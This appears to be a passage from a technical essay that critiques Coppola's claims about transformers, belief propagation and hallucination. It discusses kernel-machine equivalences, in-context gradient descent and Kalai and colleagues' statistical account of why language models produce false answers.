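Like Coppola's theorem, this one has a limitation. In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients $a_i$ are fixed, but here, as Domingos acknowledges, $a_i$ and $b$ depend on the input. If they could depend on it in any way, the formula would fit every function. With a single training example, for instance, we could set $a_1=(y(x)-b)/K(x,x_1)$ wherever $K$ isn't zero. The theorem avoids this problem by specifying $a_i$ separately, as an average of how strongly the loss pushed the model's output for example $i$ up or down during training. It also distinguishes trained models from untrained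 ones, because before training the sum is zero and only the initial model $b$ remains.

Domingos argues that the theorem explains why deep networks seem to memorise examples and why they fail on inputs far from their training data. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) tested this idea in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* On simple problems, the kernel helped them understand a network's predictions. When they taught a network to judge whether shapes were connected, they found limits both to what the network could do and to how well the kernel explained it. The theorem also can't explain why transformers beat Bayesian networks, since Domingos points out that it applies to Bayesian networks trained by gradient descent too.

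Even so, this line of work has been productive. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removed the need for infinitely small steps, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) covers learning rates that change during training. Domingos left open whether his result extends to other variants of gradient descent. *ExPLAIND* (2025) derives a similar formula for AdamW, a common variant, and uses it to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. *TRAK* (2023) uses a related kernel approximation for the same purpose. Identifying which examples influenced an output is useful even if it doesn't explain why deep learning works.

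Joshi's equivalence between transformers and graph neural networks is closer to Coppola's. In a graph attention network, each node takes a weighted average of vectors from its neighbours. If every token is a neighbour of every other, the equations are those of a transformer. This holds for any weights, but it is a much weaker claim than Coppola's, because the learned vectors passed between nodes don't have to be probabilities. The equivalence has helped inspire graph transformers, which combine attention between all nodes with information about the graph's edges. Joshi explains the success of transformers by how well they run on current hardware, which is a difference between the two kinds of network.

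Coppola also compares his work with that of Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues, who, as he describes it, show that certain weights make a transformer perform gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. A small case shows why such a claim can be informative. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the output for 3. Gradient descent on the model $y=wx$ with squared error, starting from $w=0$ with a step size of 0.1, gives

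$$w=0.1\,(1\times2+2\times4)=1,$$

so the prediction is 3. Attention without the softmax can do the same arithmetic. With 3 as the query, the inputs as keys and the outputs as values, it gives $0.1\,(3\times2+6\times4)=3$. A second step of gradient descent raises the prediction to 4.5, while the exact answer is 6. A network that has taken one or two steps should make these particular errors, and most weights wouldn't produce them. $G(W)$ provides no such errors to look for.

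### Coppola's argument about hallucination

Coppola's explanation of hallucination starts from a theorem about finite machines. A symbol determines which state the machine moves to from each of its states, so a machine with $n$ states can respond to a symbol in only $n^n$ ways. With two states there are four: stay put, swap, always go to the first state, or always go to the second. A two-state machine can therefore sort symbols into at most four groups, which Coppola calls concepts, however many symbols it is given.

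He then argues as follows:

1. We can ask whether an output is correct only if some finite procedure can check it.
2. A finite procedure can distinguish only finitely many concepts.
3. Declaring a knowledge base supplies the procedure. Given the rule that all men are mortal and a list of individuals, the system writes out the rule for Jack, for Jill and so on, and each resulting proposition becomes a node in a factor graph. Coppola calls this grounding.
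4. An ordinary language model has no such procedure, so it has no concepts, and there is no fact of the matter about whether its outputs are correct.

He concludes that hallucination "is not a bug that scaling can fix".

The theorem is correct, but the fourth step doesn't follow from it. A finite checker implies finitely many concepts, but this doesn't mean that a system without a checker has none. A language model on real hardware is also a finite machine, with fixed weights, limited precision and a limited context window, so by the theorem it has a finite set of concepts in the same sense. The limit isn't restrictive either. A machine with only 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states, so $n^n$ has more than 3,000 digits.

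These "concepts" also have little to do with meaning. In his BP transformer, Coppola identifies a concept with a node's type, its index and its neighbour's index, which allows $2n^2$ combinations for a graph with $n$ nodes. The dating example has three nodes and therefore 18 combinations, any of which refers to Jack or Jill only if a person decides that it does.

The paper also defines hallucination in two incompatible ways. Under the formal definition, a system hallucinates if its belief at a node differs from the exact posterior given the knowledge base and the evidence. By this standard, the transformer Coppola trained hallucinated on all four test graphs he prints, because its answers were close but not exact. Later, he writes that a hallucination is a token with no matching concept in the knowledge base, not a wrong answer. Without a knowledge base, the formal definition can't apply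 to anything a language model writes, while under the later one everything it writes is a hallucination, including "Paris is the capital of France".

When people complain that a model hallucinates, they ordinarily mean that it said something false, and neither definition captures this. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, so all three answers were false, whether or not anyone had declared a knowledge base.

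Suppose someone declares a knowledge base that wrongly lists his birthday as 3 July. Exact inference would return that date with certainty, and under the formal definition it wouldn't be a hallucination. So even if Coppola's construction worked, his guarantee for trees would rule out only errors of inference, not false answers that come from false entries in the knowledge base.

Others have also measured truth against a fixed set of statements. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, a fact is a statement that can occur in the distribution of documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. This can be a reasonable simplification for proving theorems, but it isn't an account of truth.

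### An exact posterior can still produce a false answer

Kalai and colleagues avoid this restriction by starting from any division of plausible statements into valid ones, $\mathcal V$, and errors, $\mathcal E$. They then relate generating statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors. We use the language model as the judge, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

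$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual probability in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to make it small, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss.

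If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model might give each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It is therefore wrong about all the valid items, which are half the test. With $\delta=0$, the formula gives an error rate of at least $1-1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

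This model assigns a probability of 1/365 to every date, which is the correct posterior if we know nothing about the person and ignore seasonal patterns in births. By Coppola's formal definition, it isn't hallucinating. The falsehood appears only when the model picks a date and states it. So a proof that language models compute exact posteriors would not show that their statements are true.

For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% do, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of such facts. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. Their theorem subtracts correction terms, which matter unless the dataset is large. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error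 rate is only about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million. They also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to 20%, so the estimate is about right.

A Bayesian network trained to reproduce the same text would have the same limit, because the limit doesn't depend on transformers, or even on predicting one word at a time.

The limit depends on calibration, though, so it applies mainly to models before post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The database would have to be correct. This is the sensible part of Coppola's case for grounding, but the system avoids errors by declining to answer, which doesn't require belief propagation.

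"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests that assistants keep guessing because tests reward it. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. With $t=0.9$ a mistake loses 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses 1 point on average, and abstaining is better. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives, not on an experiment that changed the scoring and measured the effect.

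The statistical account supports part of Coppola's claim about scaling. Adding parameters doesn't change how often a birthday appears in the training data, so a larger model trained on the same text would face the same limit before post-training. But other errors do depend on the model. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one, also without a declared knowledge base. And if a birthday is missing from the training data, a model of any size could avoid the error by answering "I don't know" when no date is much more likely than the rest.
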